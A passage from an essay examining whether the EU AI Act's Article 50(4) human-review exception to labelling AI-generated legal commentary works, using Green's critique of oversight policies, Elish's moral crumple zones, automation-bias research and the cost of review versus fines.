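Ben Green argues that this kind of rule can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people generally can't do the job these policies give them, partly because of automation bias, so the policies provide a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system and defend it by pointing to the official who has the final say, which lets both the agency and the vendor avoid blame for the system's faults.

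Article 50(4) seems open to part of this criticism. When the poor reviewer in the table signs off, 100 errors remain but the text no longer needs a label. Readers might have been more careful with a labelled text.

However, the argument is weaker for commentary than for government, because a reader can open another commentary, while someone refused a benefit by an algorithm can't choose another agency. The exception also doesn't legalise any commentary that would otherwise be banned, since the publisher could have released the same notes with a label. And a missing label never guaranteed much, because people also write careless commentary and publish it without a warning.

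Green wants agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit their case to public review. This remedy also suits publishers fairly well. A publisher could do something similar by planting errors in a draft and publishing the share that its scholar found. The EU could have made such a test a condition of dropping the label, though small publishers would have found it a burden and authorities would have had to judge whether the planted errors were realistic.

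### Elish and the person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about people who work with automated systems, as reviewers do. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

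One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft while trying to regain control. Much of the blame went to the pilots. She points out that automation had left pilots with little practice flying by hand, and that the crew had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions.

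A freelance scholar could end up in a similar position. Suppose a publisher pays the scholar for 100 hours to review 10,000 notes, which allows 36 seconds for each, and prints the scholar's name on the title page. If a reader then finds an invented ruling, the scholar's reputation suffers, even though the publisher chose the model and the schedule.

EU law gives the scholar some protection. The European Commission says that the duty to label falls on the organization using the AI, even if it brings in freelancers, and that employees who follow its instructions have no separate duty. The Commission also expects whoever holds editorial responsibility to have real legal responsibility for the publication, so a publisher can't easily transfer editorial responsibility to a scholar who has no power to stop the release. Readers may still blame the scholar whose name they see, so scholars who lend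 their names should insist on enough time to review the notes and the right to reject them.

Wikipedia's rule for OKA's paid translators also shifts blame to individuals, since it blocks the translator rather than the association that set the working conditions. Some of that blame is probably fair if OKA's account of the worst case is right.

### Does responsibility lead to better checking?

Defenders of the exception can reply that mistakes are expensive for a publisher that has accepted responsibility, so it will pay for proper checking beforehand. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* points out that editorial responsibility brings legal responsibility for the content. A publisher that drops the label therefore takes on some risk.

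Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. A publisher should therefore probably hold its scholars accountable for accuracy rather than for the number of notes they finish. But people in a laboratory expect to be questioned the same day, whereas an error in a commentary may go unnoticed for years.

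OKA's stricter sourcing rule is weaker evidence for the same view. OKA adopted it after volunteers complained and Wikipedia threatened to block OKA's translators, so public embarrassment may have mattered more than any formal responsibility. Article 50(4) has applied for only four months, and nobody appears to have measured whether it has changed how much publishers check.

The fines probably encourage labelling more than checking. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A publisher with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000. At five minutes a note and €25 an hour, reviewing 10,000 notes costs about €21,000, while adding a label costs almost nothing and also removes the risk of a fine. The publisher will pay for the review only if it expects the label to put off enough readers, or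 if it cares about the errors for other reasons.
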